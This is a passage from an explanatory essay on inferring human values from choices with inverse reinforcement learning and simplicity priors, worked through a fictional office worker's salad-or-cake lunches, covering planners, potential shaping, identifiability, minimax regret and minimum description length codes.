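# Identifying human values from finite behavioural evidence with simplicity priors

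## The question and a running example

Several fields try to infer what people want from what they choose. Economists estimate consumers' preferences from what they buy. In computer science, researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) write algorithms that take a record of someone's behaviour and return a reward function, which represents the person's values by giving a number to each thing they might do. This is difficult because behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they go about getting it, and an observer sees only the behaviour. Someone who eats cake every day may love cake, or may want to stop and keep failing.

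When several explanations fit the same facts, a common remedy is to prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. In a formal version, the observer writes each explanation as a computer program and gives more initial credence to shorter programs. The question here is when this method can identify human values from finitely many observed choices, ranking the explanation that people would on reflection recognise as right above its rivals.

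### Mira's lunches

Mira, a fictional office worker, has either salad or cake for lunch. Some days she orders the evening before, and other days she decides at the counter. She chooses salad 90% of the time when she orders ahead and cake 80% of the time when she decides at the counter.

Real people show a similar pattern, but their average shift is far smaller than Mira's. VanEpps, Downs and Loewenstein, in *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?* (2016), compared lunches ordered for immediate eating with lunches ordered in advance, and the advance orders had about 100 fewer calories, or roughly 10%. When they imposed a longer wait on some orders, the drop was about 5% and only marginally significant. The participants were 690 employees and 195 students, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

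A *state* is a situation in which a choice comes up, and an *action* is one of the options. Mira has two states (ordering ahead and standing at the counter) and two actions (salad and cake). In richer problems an action also affects which state comes next, but in this example it does not. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. Mira's policy has π(salad|ahead) = 0.9 and π(cake|counter) = 0.8. A *reward function* R gives a number R(s, a) to each action a in each state s.

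A *planner* connects what Mira values to what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define it as a map p from reward functions to policies, which represents all of a person's skill, bias and error. A planner p and a reward function R form a *compatible* pair if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. Every compatible pair is a candidate explanation of the person's behaviour.

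One planner turns up throughout the field. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses according to

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the value of an action, meaning its reward plus whatever rewards follow if the person acts as well as possible afterwards. For a one-off lunch it is simply R(s, a). The number β sets how sharply the person responds to differences in value. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. At β = 1, Mira would pick an option worth 1.39 more than the alternative four times as often, because e^1.39 is about 4. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a form of noisy optimality: mistakes happen, and costly mistakes happen less.

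*Regret* is the value, measured by the true reward function, that a person loses by following a policy π instead of the best one. Starting from state s, it is V*(s) − V^π(s), the value of acting optimally minus the value of following π.

The *likelihood* of an explanation is the probability of the choices the observer saw if that explanation is true. The *prior* is the probability the observer gave the explanation before seeing those choices. The observer multiplies the two for each explanation, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Each rescaled result is a *posterior*, the observer's updated probability for that explanation.

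### Five explanations of the same lunches

Here are five accounts of Mira, each with a short name.

1. She values health and gives in to temptation when the cake is in front of her (temptation).
2. She values cake, and orders salad ahead to look respectable to colleagues who can see the order list (respectability).
3. She values nothing, and follows a habit table with one line for each situation (habit).
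4. She values doing exactly what she does (self-copying).
5. She values the opposite of what she values in the temptation account, and is systematically bad at getting it (reversal).

All five can fit her policy exactly. The table gives one set of numbers for each, using β = 1 wherever Boltzmann-rational choice is assumed.

| Explanation | Reward ahead (salad / cake) | Reward at the counter (salad / cake) | Planner |
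|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | 34.68 / 18.73 | 34.68 / 18.73 | Discounts delayed rewards, then Boltzmann-rational |
| Respectability | 3.58 / 1.39 | 0 / 1.39 | Boltzmann-rational |
| Habit | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Fixed table that ignores the reward |
| Self-copying | −0.11 / −2.30 | −1.61 / −0.22 | Boltzmann-rational |
| Reversal | −34.68 / −18.73 | −34.68 / −18.73 | Flips the sign of the reward, then decides as in temptation |

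The temptation row uses a model of impatience from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). In *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward d steps in the future counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full size. Suppose k = 1, the reward from cake comes at lunch, the reward from salad comes one step later, and the evening before is one step before lunch. At the lunch counter, cake counts for its full 18.73 and salad for half of 34.68, or 17.34, so cake leads by 1.39 and Mira chooses it 80% of the time. The evening before, cake counts for 9.37 and salad for 11.56, so salad leads by about 2.2 and she chooses it 90% of the time. Her preference changes because the rewards are closer at lunch, although her values stay the same.

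The self-copying row is even easier to construct. Each entry is the natural logarithm of the probability that Mira takes that action, and the exponential in the Boltzmann formula turns it back into the probability. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an observer can build such a reward function for anyone and that it fits perfectly. In the reversal row, the two minus signs cancel.

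Most people would choose temptation, or perhaps respectability. In this example, temptation is the *intended* pair, which matches considered human judgement about what Mira wants and where she errs. Habit and self-copying are *degenerate* pairs because their planner or reward is a copy of the policy, so they provide no useful information about values. Reversal is the *sign-flipped* pair.

Calling temptation the intended pair is a judgement, because it treats the evening order as sincere and the choice at the counter as the mistake. There is evidence that advance choices are distorted too. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen had people choose between fruit and junk food to be received a week later, and how hungry people were when choosing significantly affected what they picked. Temptation can also describe more than one planner. *Naive* agents, in the terms of Evans and colleagues,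 do not foresee that they will give in, while *sophisticated* agents do and plan to avoid it. A sophisticated Mira might order ahead to keep herself from giving in later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that "using" hyperbolic discounting can be formalised in several ways, and that anyone modelling a person who does so has to pick one.

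### Predicting Mira and helping her

Suppose an observer records ten advance orders, nine of them salad, and ten choices at the counter, eight of them cake. All five explanations give that exact sequence the same probability, 0.9⁹ × 0.1 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.00026. For these two kinds of lunch the five are *prediction-identical*, meaning they give the same probability to every possible observation. Someone who only needs to predict how much cake to bake can therefore use any of the five.

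Suppose an assistant offers to take over Mira's lunches. If the temptation explanation is right, the assistant should order salad every day, or at least get her to commit the evening before. If respectability is right, it should find her a private way to order cake. If habit is right, it can't help, because no lunch is better for her than any other. If self-copying is right, it should leave her choices alone, because she already gets what she wants, apart from slight noise in her choices. If reversal is right, it should bring her cake and keep salad away from her.

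If the assistant acts on temptation when reversal is true, each salad it orders leaves Mira worse off by 34.68 − 18.73 = 15.95, based on the numbers in the table. This is the largest loss the example allows. Choosing for herself, she would have lost on average about 14.4 per lunch when ordering ahead and 3.2 at the counter. A confident assistant with a perfect record of predicting her choices would therefore have left her worse off than no assistant. Evans and colleagues make the same point with a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit, where a model may predict the smoking well and still miss what the person values.

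For some purposes the distinction does not matter. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that learns from an expert and performs nearly as well, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This is useful for teaching a machine a skill, but less useful for Mira, since matching her performance means eating cake at the counter four times out of five, whatever she thinks of it afterwards. Skalse and Abate likewise say that the inferred preferences need not be the true ones for imitation, but must be for understanding a person's motives.

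Economists make a similar distinction between models that summarise behaviour and *structural* models that try to recover the preferences behind it. Rawat and Rust's example is Denmark's tax on new cars, which had long been among the highest in the world and had varied little, so researchers could learn almost nothing from past data about what a lower tax would do. They used a structural model of what car buyers want to work out the effects of tax rates nobody had tried, and whether people would be better off under them.

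### From revealed preference to Occam's razor

Paul Samuelson introduced to economics the idea of inferring preferences from choices in 1938. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that a consumer who picks one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's *weak axiom* requires that the consumer never reveal the opposite preference on another occasion.

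Mira fails this test if salad and cake cost the same, since she reveals a preference for salad on some days and for cake on others. She may still be consistent if a salad that colleagues see on the order list is a different good from a salad at the counter. Or she may be making mistakes. The axiom detects the conflict but gives no basis for choosing between these explanations.

Samuelson's theory also assumed that the observer could see a consumer's entire demand function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat found the exact condition under which some utility function accounts for every purchase in a finite set. When the condition holds, there are usually many such functions.

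Computer scientists came to the problem later. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell tried to recover the reward function behind observed behaviour, which they assumed was optimal. They immediately encountered a problem they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. As a heuristic, they chose a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms its competitors by as much as possible. Later work replaced perfect choice with noisy choice. Rawat and Rust show that the resulting formula is the multinomial logit, which econometricians had already been using for decades with a different explanation of where the noise comes from.

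This kind of noise does not explain Mira's switch in the way most people would want, because a Boltzmann-rational planner alone allows explanations based on respectability or self-copying, but never temptation. Evans and colleagues therefore let the observer infer the bias along with the preferences. In one of their examples, an agent eats twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. Their method gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, whereas an observer who does not allow for time inconsistency would conclude that the agent prefers doughnuts. But the 0.59 depends on which planners they included. They considered two types of impatient agent, agents who do not discount, and various amounts of noise and false belief, but no habit tables or planners that flip the sign of the reward.

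Armstrong and Mindermann removed that restriction and allowed any planner. They put a simplicity prior over planner-reward pairs and concluded that degenerate pairs are among the shortest explanations of a person's behaviour. They also concluded that the sign-flipped pair is about as short as the intended one. Their paper appeared at a conference in 2018, and much of the later argument over simplicity and values responds to it.

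### What more lunches could settle

A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Rawat and Rust ask whether the map from preferences and beliefs to a policy can be inverted, so that the policy determines the preferences and beliefs. The answer depends on the kind of data the observer can get. No number of lunches of Mira's two kinds can distinguish temptation from respectability. Letting her order ahead in private could, since she would then take cake 80% of the time if respectability is right and keep taking salad if temptation is right. This experiment still would not rule out self-copying, because the observer can add another line to the reward function that copies whatever she does in private.

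*Learnable from finite data* is a different property, and it concerns explanations that do disagree about what the observer will see. Suppose a sixth explanation has Mira taking cake at the counter 70% of the time. Ten choices with eight cakes favour 80% over 70% by a factor of only 1.3. A thousand choices in the same proportion favour it by a factor of about 150 billion, so more observations are enough to tell these explanations apart.

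A prior can also *select* an explanation when the data cannot distinguish it from its rivals. If two explanations are prediction-identical, their likelihoods cancel, so the ratio of their posteriors always equals the ratio of their priors. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of length, an explanation 20 bits shorter than such a rival starts out about a million times more probable and stays exactly that far ahead after any number of lunches. The observer strongly favours the shorter explanation, but the lunches are no evidence for it over its rival. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only this kind of case. They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so the problem they identify cannot come from a shortage of data.

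## What choices reveal when the decision process is known

Suppose the observer knows Mira's planner and has watched enough lunches to know her policy too. The second assumption is mild in principle, because if a person returns to every state again and again, the share of times they take each action there converges on its true probability (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). Any remaining ambiguity is a failure of identification, which economists have kept separate from sampling error since Tjalling Koopmans formalised the distinction in 1949, according to Manski (2026) in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*.

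From here on, a choice may also affect what happens next. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to the next period relative to this one. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′.

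### Constant, shifted and scaled rewards

The first case is a planner that always picks the best action. If the reward is the same everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who can watch an optimal agent in one environment after another, where the reward depends only on the state. They show that these experiments can never rule out a constant reward, and that no algorithm can be guaranteed to recognise an indifferent agent without misclassifying others, because an indifferent agent may behave exactly like one with real preferences.

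Two other changes to the reward leave the optimal policies unchanged, so an observer cannot detect them. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, which preserves their order. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, which also preserves the order. Amin and Singh call two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. They prove that two reward functions are equivalent exactly when shifting and rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 makes them identical. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

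*Representational unidentifiability* is the ambiguity due to constant rewards, shifts and rescaling, which no experiment can remove. *Experimental unidentifiability* is the ambiguity between rewards that would produce different behaviour in some environment, but not in those the observer has tried. The observer can reduce it by watching the person in other, well-chosen environments.

If Mira's planner is instead Boltzmann-rational, her choices rule out a constant reward, which would make her choose at random. An observer who knows β can also infer the scale of her rewards, because doubling them would raise her rate of choosing cake at the counter from 80% to 94%. If β is unknown, the observer can recover only the product of β and the reward, and cannot tell strong preferences from careful choosing.

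### Potential shaping

A less obvious change also leaves behaviour alone. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, called a *potential*, and define a new reward

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. In effect the person pays Φ(s) on leaving a state and collects γΦ(s′) on reaching the next. One period later they pay Φ(s′), which after discounting cancels what they have just collected. Along any path the terms cancel in this way until only −Φ of the starting state is left, and that is the same whatever the person does. So every action in state s loses the same amount of value:

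Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The best action in each state stays the same. A Boltzmann-rational policy does not change either, because the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) cancels from the numerator and denominator. Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state.

The converse is the stronger result, which Kang (2026) states in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* for a *soft-optimal* planner. This planner is closely related to the Boltzmann-rational one, but the person also values keeping their future choices random. Two reward functions give the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues, who proved it in the language of reinforcement learning. In their version, the policy leaves the values of the states completely free, and for any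 values chosen, exactly one reward function produces both the policy and those values.

### Places the person never goes

Some rewards are unknown because the person's behaviour gives no evidence about them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that a reward function consistent with a soft-optimal policy can take any value in states the person never reaches. A soft-optimal planner gives every action some probability, so no choice the person could have made would have led to these states. Mira's lunches, for example, contain no information about how she would like the food in another city.

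Choices reveal less about a person's values when the planner is optimal, because an optimal person never chooses an inferior option. If Mira could walk to a bakery and never does, the observer learns that the trip is no better for her than what she does instead, but not whether it is slightly worse or terrible.

### Why noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones

The same difference shows up in states she does visit. Divide the Boltzmann-rational probabilities of two actions in the same state. The denominators are equal and cancel, which leaves exp(βQ(s, a)) / exp(βQ(s, a′)). Taking logarithms gives

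log [π(a|s) / π(a′|s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)].

Mira chooses salad 90% of the time when she orders ahead and cake 80% of the time at the counter. With β = 1, these rates give the leads already stated, 2.20 for salad and 1.39 for cake. If Mira chose optimally, she would always choose salad when ordering ahead and cake at the counter. The observer could then tell only that the lunch she chose in each state was at least as good as the other, not whether the gap was 0.01 or 100.

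Lazzati and Metelli measure how much about the reward remains undetermined when the person visits every state. For an optimal policy, the set of consistent reward functions has as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action, which is four for Mira. The inequalities shrink this set without reducing its dimension. For a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal policy, the set has only one dimension per state, which is two for Mira, because the occasional mistakes provide extra information. But this precision depends as much on the assumption about noise as on the lunches. If Mira's errors followed a normal distribution, for example, 80% would correspond to a different gap.

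Even when an agent is known to be Boltzmann-rational, its choices reveal only the differences between action values (Q) within each state. They don't determine the absolute level of Q, so states can't be compared with one another. They also don't determine how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from later rewards.

### Rewards, beliefs and patience

So far the observer has known how Mira discounts the future and what she expects to follow from each choice. Economists often don't know these things about the people they study. Rawat and Rust write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions, and count

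1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

unknowns. The first is the discount factor, the next group is rewards and the last is beliefs about what leads to what. The policy supplies |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. For two states and two actions that is 11 unknowns and 2 known quantities. The total depends on the bookkeeping, since a full reward function has |S||A| entries and probabilities must add up to one. Counting that way gives 9 unknowns, still against 2.

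Rust in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, showed that knowing a policy is not enough to separate the three components. The theorem of Cao and colleagues shows why. It holds for any discount factor below 1 and any transition probabilities, so an observer can assume that Mira ignores the future, or that she believes cake makes people fit, and still find a reward function that matches her lunch choices exactly.

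Researchers can infer more if they assume some of the unknowns in advance. A common assumption, called *rational expectations*, is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the researcher can estimate from data. Occasionally the reward is obvious instead. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game. With that reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, Anderson and colleagues could infer what servers believed about where to aim.

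### The same lunches under two rewards

In this example, Mira's lunch affects her next day. If she eats salad, she remembers to order ahead for the next day. If she eats cake, she dozes through the evening, forgets to order, and has to decide at the counter. We set γ = 0.5 and β = 1 and use her usual policy.

Reward A is the self-copying reward from the earlier table, shifted up so that the better lunch in each state is worth 0. Applying potential shaping to A, with Φ = 0 for ordering ahead and Φ = −4 for the counter, gives reward B. At the counter, the shaping formula gives 0 + 0.5 × (−4) − (−4) = 2 for cake and −1.39 + 0.5 × 0 − (−4) = 2.61 for salad.

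| State and lunch | Next day | Reward A | Reward B | Action value, A | Action value, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, salad | Ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ahead, cake | Counter | −2.20 | −4.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Counter, salad | Ahead | −1.39 | 2.61 | −1.39 | 2.61 |
| Counter, cake | Counter | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

In both of the last two columns, salad leads by 2.20 when Mira orders ahead and cake leads by 1.39 at the counter, so the two rewards produce the same policy, but for different reasons. Under A, she prefers cake to salad at the counter. Under B, she prefers salad in both situations, but she also enjoys being at the counter, perhaps for the company, and she eats cake because it brings her back there the next day.

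Now the canteen starts drawing lots each evening to decide who orders ahead. Lunch no longer affects the next day, so only the immediate rewards matter. At the counter, cake is better than salad by 1.39 under A, while salad is better by 0.61 under B. An observer using A would expect Mira to keep choosing cake 80% of the time, and one using B would expect 35%. Her lunches from before the change could not have shown whether A or B was right, however many were observed.

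This is because B has the old consequences built into it. Its −4.20 for cake ordered ahead includes −2 for ending up at the counter, and the −2 remains even after cake stops leading there. An observer could instead make the reward depend on the next state as well, so that the −2 applied only when she ended up at the counter. The shaping would then be harmless in any environment. But an observer can't tell from Mira's old lunches whether the −2 belongs to the counter or to the cake, because the cake always led to the counter.

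Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which the same difficulty arose with a simulated four-legged ant. The researchers disabled two of the ant's legs. One method had learned a reward tied to the original dynamics, and the ant trained with it failed completely. A second method estimated the shaping term separately, and the reward it recovered let the ant develop a new crawling gait. The second method's guarantee holds only if actions have deterministic outcomes and the reward depends only on the state. Mira's reward breaks the second condition. Salad and cake each lead to the same place whichever state she is in, so if she cared only about states, she would favour the same lunch in both.

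Economists more often use an *anchor action*, an action in each state whose reward they take as known. This supplies the one missing number per state. Kang calls it a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Suppose B is Mira's true reward, and an observer assumes that salad is worth 0 in both states. The observer then infers that cake is worth −2.89 when she orders ahead and 0.69 at the counter, and these rewards reproduce her policy perfectly. But after the canteen's change, the observer would predict that she chooses cake at the counter 67% of the time, when the true figure is 35%. Kang's description holds until the consequences of lunch change, at which point Rawat and Rust's warning applies.

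Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe Lee and colleagues' study of serialised fiction, in which readers could always stop reading and the researchers set the payoff from stopping to zero.

### Which ambiguity matters for which use

Skalse and Abate give a general test for when an ambiguity is harmless. Let f map a reward to the data an observer sees, such as a policy, and let g map a reward to what the observer wants to know, such as the best action in a new environment. The ambiguity of the data is harmless for that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Each function sorts all possible rewards into classes that produce the same output, which they call the function's *invariance partition*. The test is therefore whether every class of f fits inside a single class of g.

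Rewards A and B are in the same class when f gives Mira's old policy or when g gives the best lunch under the old arrangement. They are in different classes when g gives the best lunch after the canteen draws lots. The table applies this test to each ambiguity.

| What the observer cannot settle | Best action in the same environment | Best action after transitions change | Size of a gain or loss in the same environment |
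|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an optimal agent is indifferent | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| A constant added to every reward | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Scale, if β is unknown | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless |
| Rewards in states never visited | Harmless if the plan avoids them | Harmful if the change opens them up | Harmless if the plan avoids them |

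The column on gains and losses matters to anyone who has to weigh Mira's lunch against something else, such as its price or a colleague's preferences. Shaping doesn't change these gains and losses because it shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

A and B still make the same predictions after some changes to the environment. Suppose the canteen keeps the old arrangement and offers a bonus worth 1 to Mira for each salad she takes at the counter. Adding 1 to the same entry of A and B doesn't change the difference between them, which is still a pure shaping term, so both predict that her cake rate at the counter falls from 80% to 60%. Rawat and Rust cite two groups of researchers who have found other classes of predictions that hold even though the reward is only partially identified.

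Skalse and Abate prove that anything computed from an ambiguous object inherits the ambiguity. If Mira's policy does not contain the information the observer needs, no statistic, summary or model derived from the policy alone will contain it either, so a better algorithm cannot change the result of the test.

### Acting on a set of rewards

An assistant may still have to choose Mira's lunch while many rewards remain possible. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing approaches into three groups. *Best-case* methods pick one consistent reward, more or less arbitrarily, and act as if it were true. *Worst-case* methods minimise the largest loss over all consistent rewards. *Average-case* methods minimise the average loss, which requires a weight for each reward.

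They favour minimising the average loss. Because the value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, this is equivalent to planning with the average reward, which they call the *centroid*. The difficulty is choosing how to weight the reward functions in that average. A common choice treats every reward function with entries between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but they show that this favours some policies over others before any data are observed. They replace it with a set of rewards that has bounded values and bounded differences between actions, constructed so that every policy of the relevant kind gets equal weight.

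For a Boltzmann-rational planner the centroid then has a short formula. Up to shifting and scaling it is

log [π(a|s) / max π(a′|s)],

where the maximum is over the actions in that state. Applied to Mira, this gives 0 and −2.20 when she orders ahead, and −1.39 and 0 at the counter, which is exactly reward A. The unknown values of the states are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average out, and only a copy of the policy is left.

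An assistant using the centroid would therefore go on serving Mira cake at the counter after the canteen's change. Lazzati and Metelli report similar behaviour in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid. When they reversed the effect of the movement actions, their method tended to replay the actions the expert had taken. They say they use the weights as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about how rewards are distributed. Their method is a reasonable way to extend someone's habits to a new setting, at least where states and actions are few enough to list, but it provides no evidence about the person's values beyond what the policy already provides.

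Manski, an economist who works on policy decisions under this kind of uncertainty, objects to picking one explanation in the first place. He criticises the use of Occam's razor to choose among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. However one defines simplicity, he writes, he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he adds that the defenders of the razor have not asked whether using it leads to good decisions. Among the alternatives he describes is the *minimax-regret* rule, which keeps every possibility open. In the notation used here it selects the choice c that solves

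min over c of max over R of [max over d of w(d, R) − w(c, R)],

where w(c, R) is the welfare from choice c if R is the true reward, and d ranges over all the available choices. The bracket is the regret of c under R.

Suppose A and B are the only two possibilities after the canteen's change, and the assistant is choosing for Mira at the counter. If it always serves cake, its regret per lunch is zero if A is true and 0.61 if B is. If it always serves salad, its regret is 1.39 if A is true and zero if B is. Cake therefore has the smaller maximum regret. But Manski shows that a planner who can divide a population between two treatments can reduce maximum regret further by using both, and the same arithmetic applies to a series of lunches. If the assistant serves salad 31% of the time, its average regret is 0.43 whichever reward is true.

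He also discusses *maximin*, which selects the choice with the best worst-case welfare. It is a poor fit for this problem because it compares absolute levels of welfare across rewards. Subtracting 10 from every entry of B would not change Mira's behaviour, but it would switch the maximin choice from cake to salad. It would not affect regret, which is a difference within each reward.

Minimax regret depends on which rewards are on the list. Under A, being at the counter is worth the same to Mira as ordering ahead, and under B it is worth 4 more. If the assistant allows for any difference between −4 and 4, the largest possible loss from serving salad rises to 3.39, and the recommended share of salad drops to 15%. If it sets no limit on the difference, both possible losses are infinite and the rule gives no guidance. Lazzati and Metelli find the same problem in general, and worst-case methods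 have to restrict the rewards to a bounded set. The assistant therefore needs a limit on how much more Mira could value one situation than the other, and it cannot learn that limit from her lunches.

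## Description length as a prior over explanations

When several explanations fit a person's choices, a simplicity prior ranks them by length. To use such a prior, an observer has to decide how to write explanations down and whether to pick the shortest or average over all of them. The arguments for preferring short explanations support some of these decisions better than others.

### Codes and probabilities

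A *code* gives each explanation its own string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. The *description length* L of an explanation is the number of bits in its codeword. In a *prefix code*, no codeword is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code, but 0, 10 and 01 do not, because 01 begins with 0. With a prefix code, a reader can tell where each codeword ends without separators between them. This is useful because the description of an explanation has several parts, such as a planner followed by a list of rewards.

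Every prefix code determines a prior. If a fair coin toss sets each bit of a sequence, the chance that the sequence begins with a particular codeword of L bits is 2^−L. The sequence can't begin with two different codewords, because one would then be a prefix of the other, which a prefix code forbids. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, a result known as *Kraft's inequality*. The observer can assign a prior probability of 2^−L to an explanation whose codeword has L bits, so each extra bit halves the prior.

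Conversely, any prior P gives a prefix code with lengths −log₂ P, rounded up to whole bits. Grünwald (2004) calls this correspondence the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. Every prior therefore favours short descriptions in some code, so a preference for simplicity does not determine which explanations to favour until the observer has chosen the code.

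### The two-part formula

The *minimum description length* principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, applies the same idea to data. In its original form, the observer chooses the explanation H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the explanation, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D with its help. If H is true, the code that is shortest on average uses −log₂ P(D|H) bits for the data. Expected choices are then cheap and surprising ones expensive. If Mira chooses salad 90% of the time when she orders ahead, a salad costs 0.15 bits and a cake 3.32.

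Substituting −log₂ P(H) for L(H) gives

L(H) + L(D|H) = −log₂ [P(H) × P(D|H)].

The bracketed expression is the prior times the likelihood, so the explanation with the shortest total description is also the most probable under the matching prior. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) shows that modern MDL also allows penalties that don't correspond to any prior, but that it still selects the most probable explanation whenever the penalty does correspond to one.

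### A toy code for Mira's lunches

The earlier record of 20 lunches has nine salads and one cake ordered ahead, and two salads and eight cakes chosen at the counter. The observer already knows which lunches were ordered ahead, so only the choices between salad and cake need describing.

In this toy code, the first few bits give the kind of explanation:

- 0 means that Mira is Boltzmann-rational, with the same rewards in both situations.
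- 10 means that she is Boltzmann-rational, with separate rewards for each situation.
- 110 means that she discounts delayed rewards, as in the temptation account, and has the same rewards in both situations.
- 111 is reserved for all other kinds.

The rewards come next, each written in six bits as a whole number from 0 to 63. The values β = 1 and k = 1 are built into the code. The table shows the best-fitting explanation of each kind.

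| Kind | Rewards (salad / cake) | Bits for kind | Bits for rewards | Bits for lunches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One preference | 0 / 0 | 1 | 12 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| Context-dependent preference | 3 / 1 ahead, 0 / 1 at the counter | 2 | 24 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| Named bias | 35 / 19 | 3 | 12 | 11.9 | 26.9 |

A single preference has to account for 11 salads and nine cakes. With whole-number values, the best fit is to value salad and cake equally, which takes one bit per lunch, no better than listing the lunches one by one. Context-dependent rewards save 7.9 bits on the lunches but take 13 more bits to state, so the single preference gives a shorter total description. With 40 lunches in the same proportions, the context-dependent rewards would give the shorter one.

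The named bias has the shortest total, because two numbers and a three-bit name account for both situations. It is 11.2 bits shorter than the context-dependent preference, which makes it about 2,300 times as probable. Of those bits, 11 come from the code and 0.2 come from the lunches, due to rounding the rewards. If the code used 15 bits to name the bias, perhaps because it had to spell out the discounting formula, the context-dependent preference would have the shorter total.

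The context-dependent rewards in the table are a rounded version of the respectability account. Changing them to 2 / 0 ahead and 0 / 1 at the counter gives a rounded version of self-copying, shifted to avoid negative numbers. The two versions have the same length and fit the lunches equally well, so this code cannot distinguish a plausible motive from a copy of Mira's behaviour.

The observer must also choose the code before seeing the lunches. Otherwise they could assign a one-bit codeword to any explanation they liked and declare it the simplest.

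### Four methods based on description length

The toy code is an example of practical two-part MDL. Three other methods also use description length, but they differ in what they return and what a computer can calculate.

| Method | What it returns | What a computer can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal MDL | The explanation with the shortest program | Upper limits on program length, but not the shortest length in general |
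| Practical two-part MDL | The explanation with the shortest total in a restricted code | The exact answer, if the search is small enough |
| Refined MDL | The best set of explanations, treated as one model | The exact answer for many models, sometimes at great cost |
| Solomonoff mixture | Predictions averaged over all explanations | Approximations with no known margin of error |

*Ideal MDL* measures length by *Kolmogorov complexity*. For a string x, this is

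K(x) = min {|p| : U(p) = x},

the length of the shortest program p that makes a universal computer U output x and stop. Here x would be a planner and a reward function written out in full. Switching to another general-purpose programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, since a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. Any program that outputs x gives an upper limit on K(x). To be sure that it is the shortest, however, the observer would have to know whether shorter programs that are still running will ever stop with the same output, and no general method can determine that.

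Practical codes avoid this problem by being less expressive, so they miss some patterns. The toy code, for example, can't express that Mira takes cake when it rains. Another approach is to limit computing time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, look for the model that gives the shortest description of the data within such a limit, and use the amount of information in that model to measure how much structure an observer can learn. They add that this structure isn't guaranteed to be useful for any particular task.

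*Refined MDL* removes the need to choose a code for individual explanations. It treats a set of explanations as one model and gives the data D the probability

max P(D|θ) / Σ max P(D′|θ),

where each maximum is over the settings θ of the model and the sum runs over all the data sets D′ that the observer might have seen. A flexible model fits many possible data sets well, which makes the denominator large. The logarithm of the denominator is the model's complexity.

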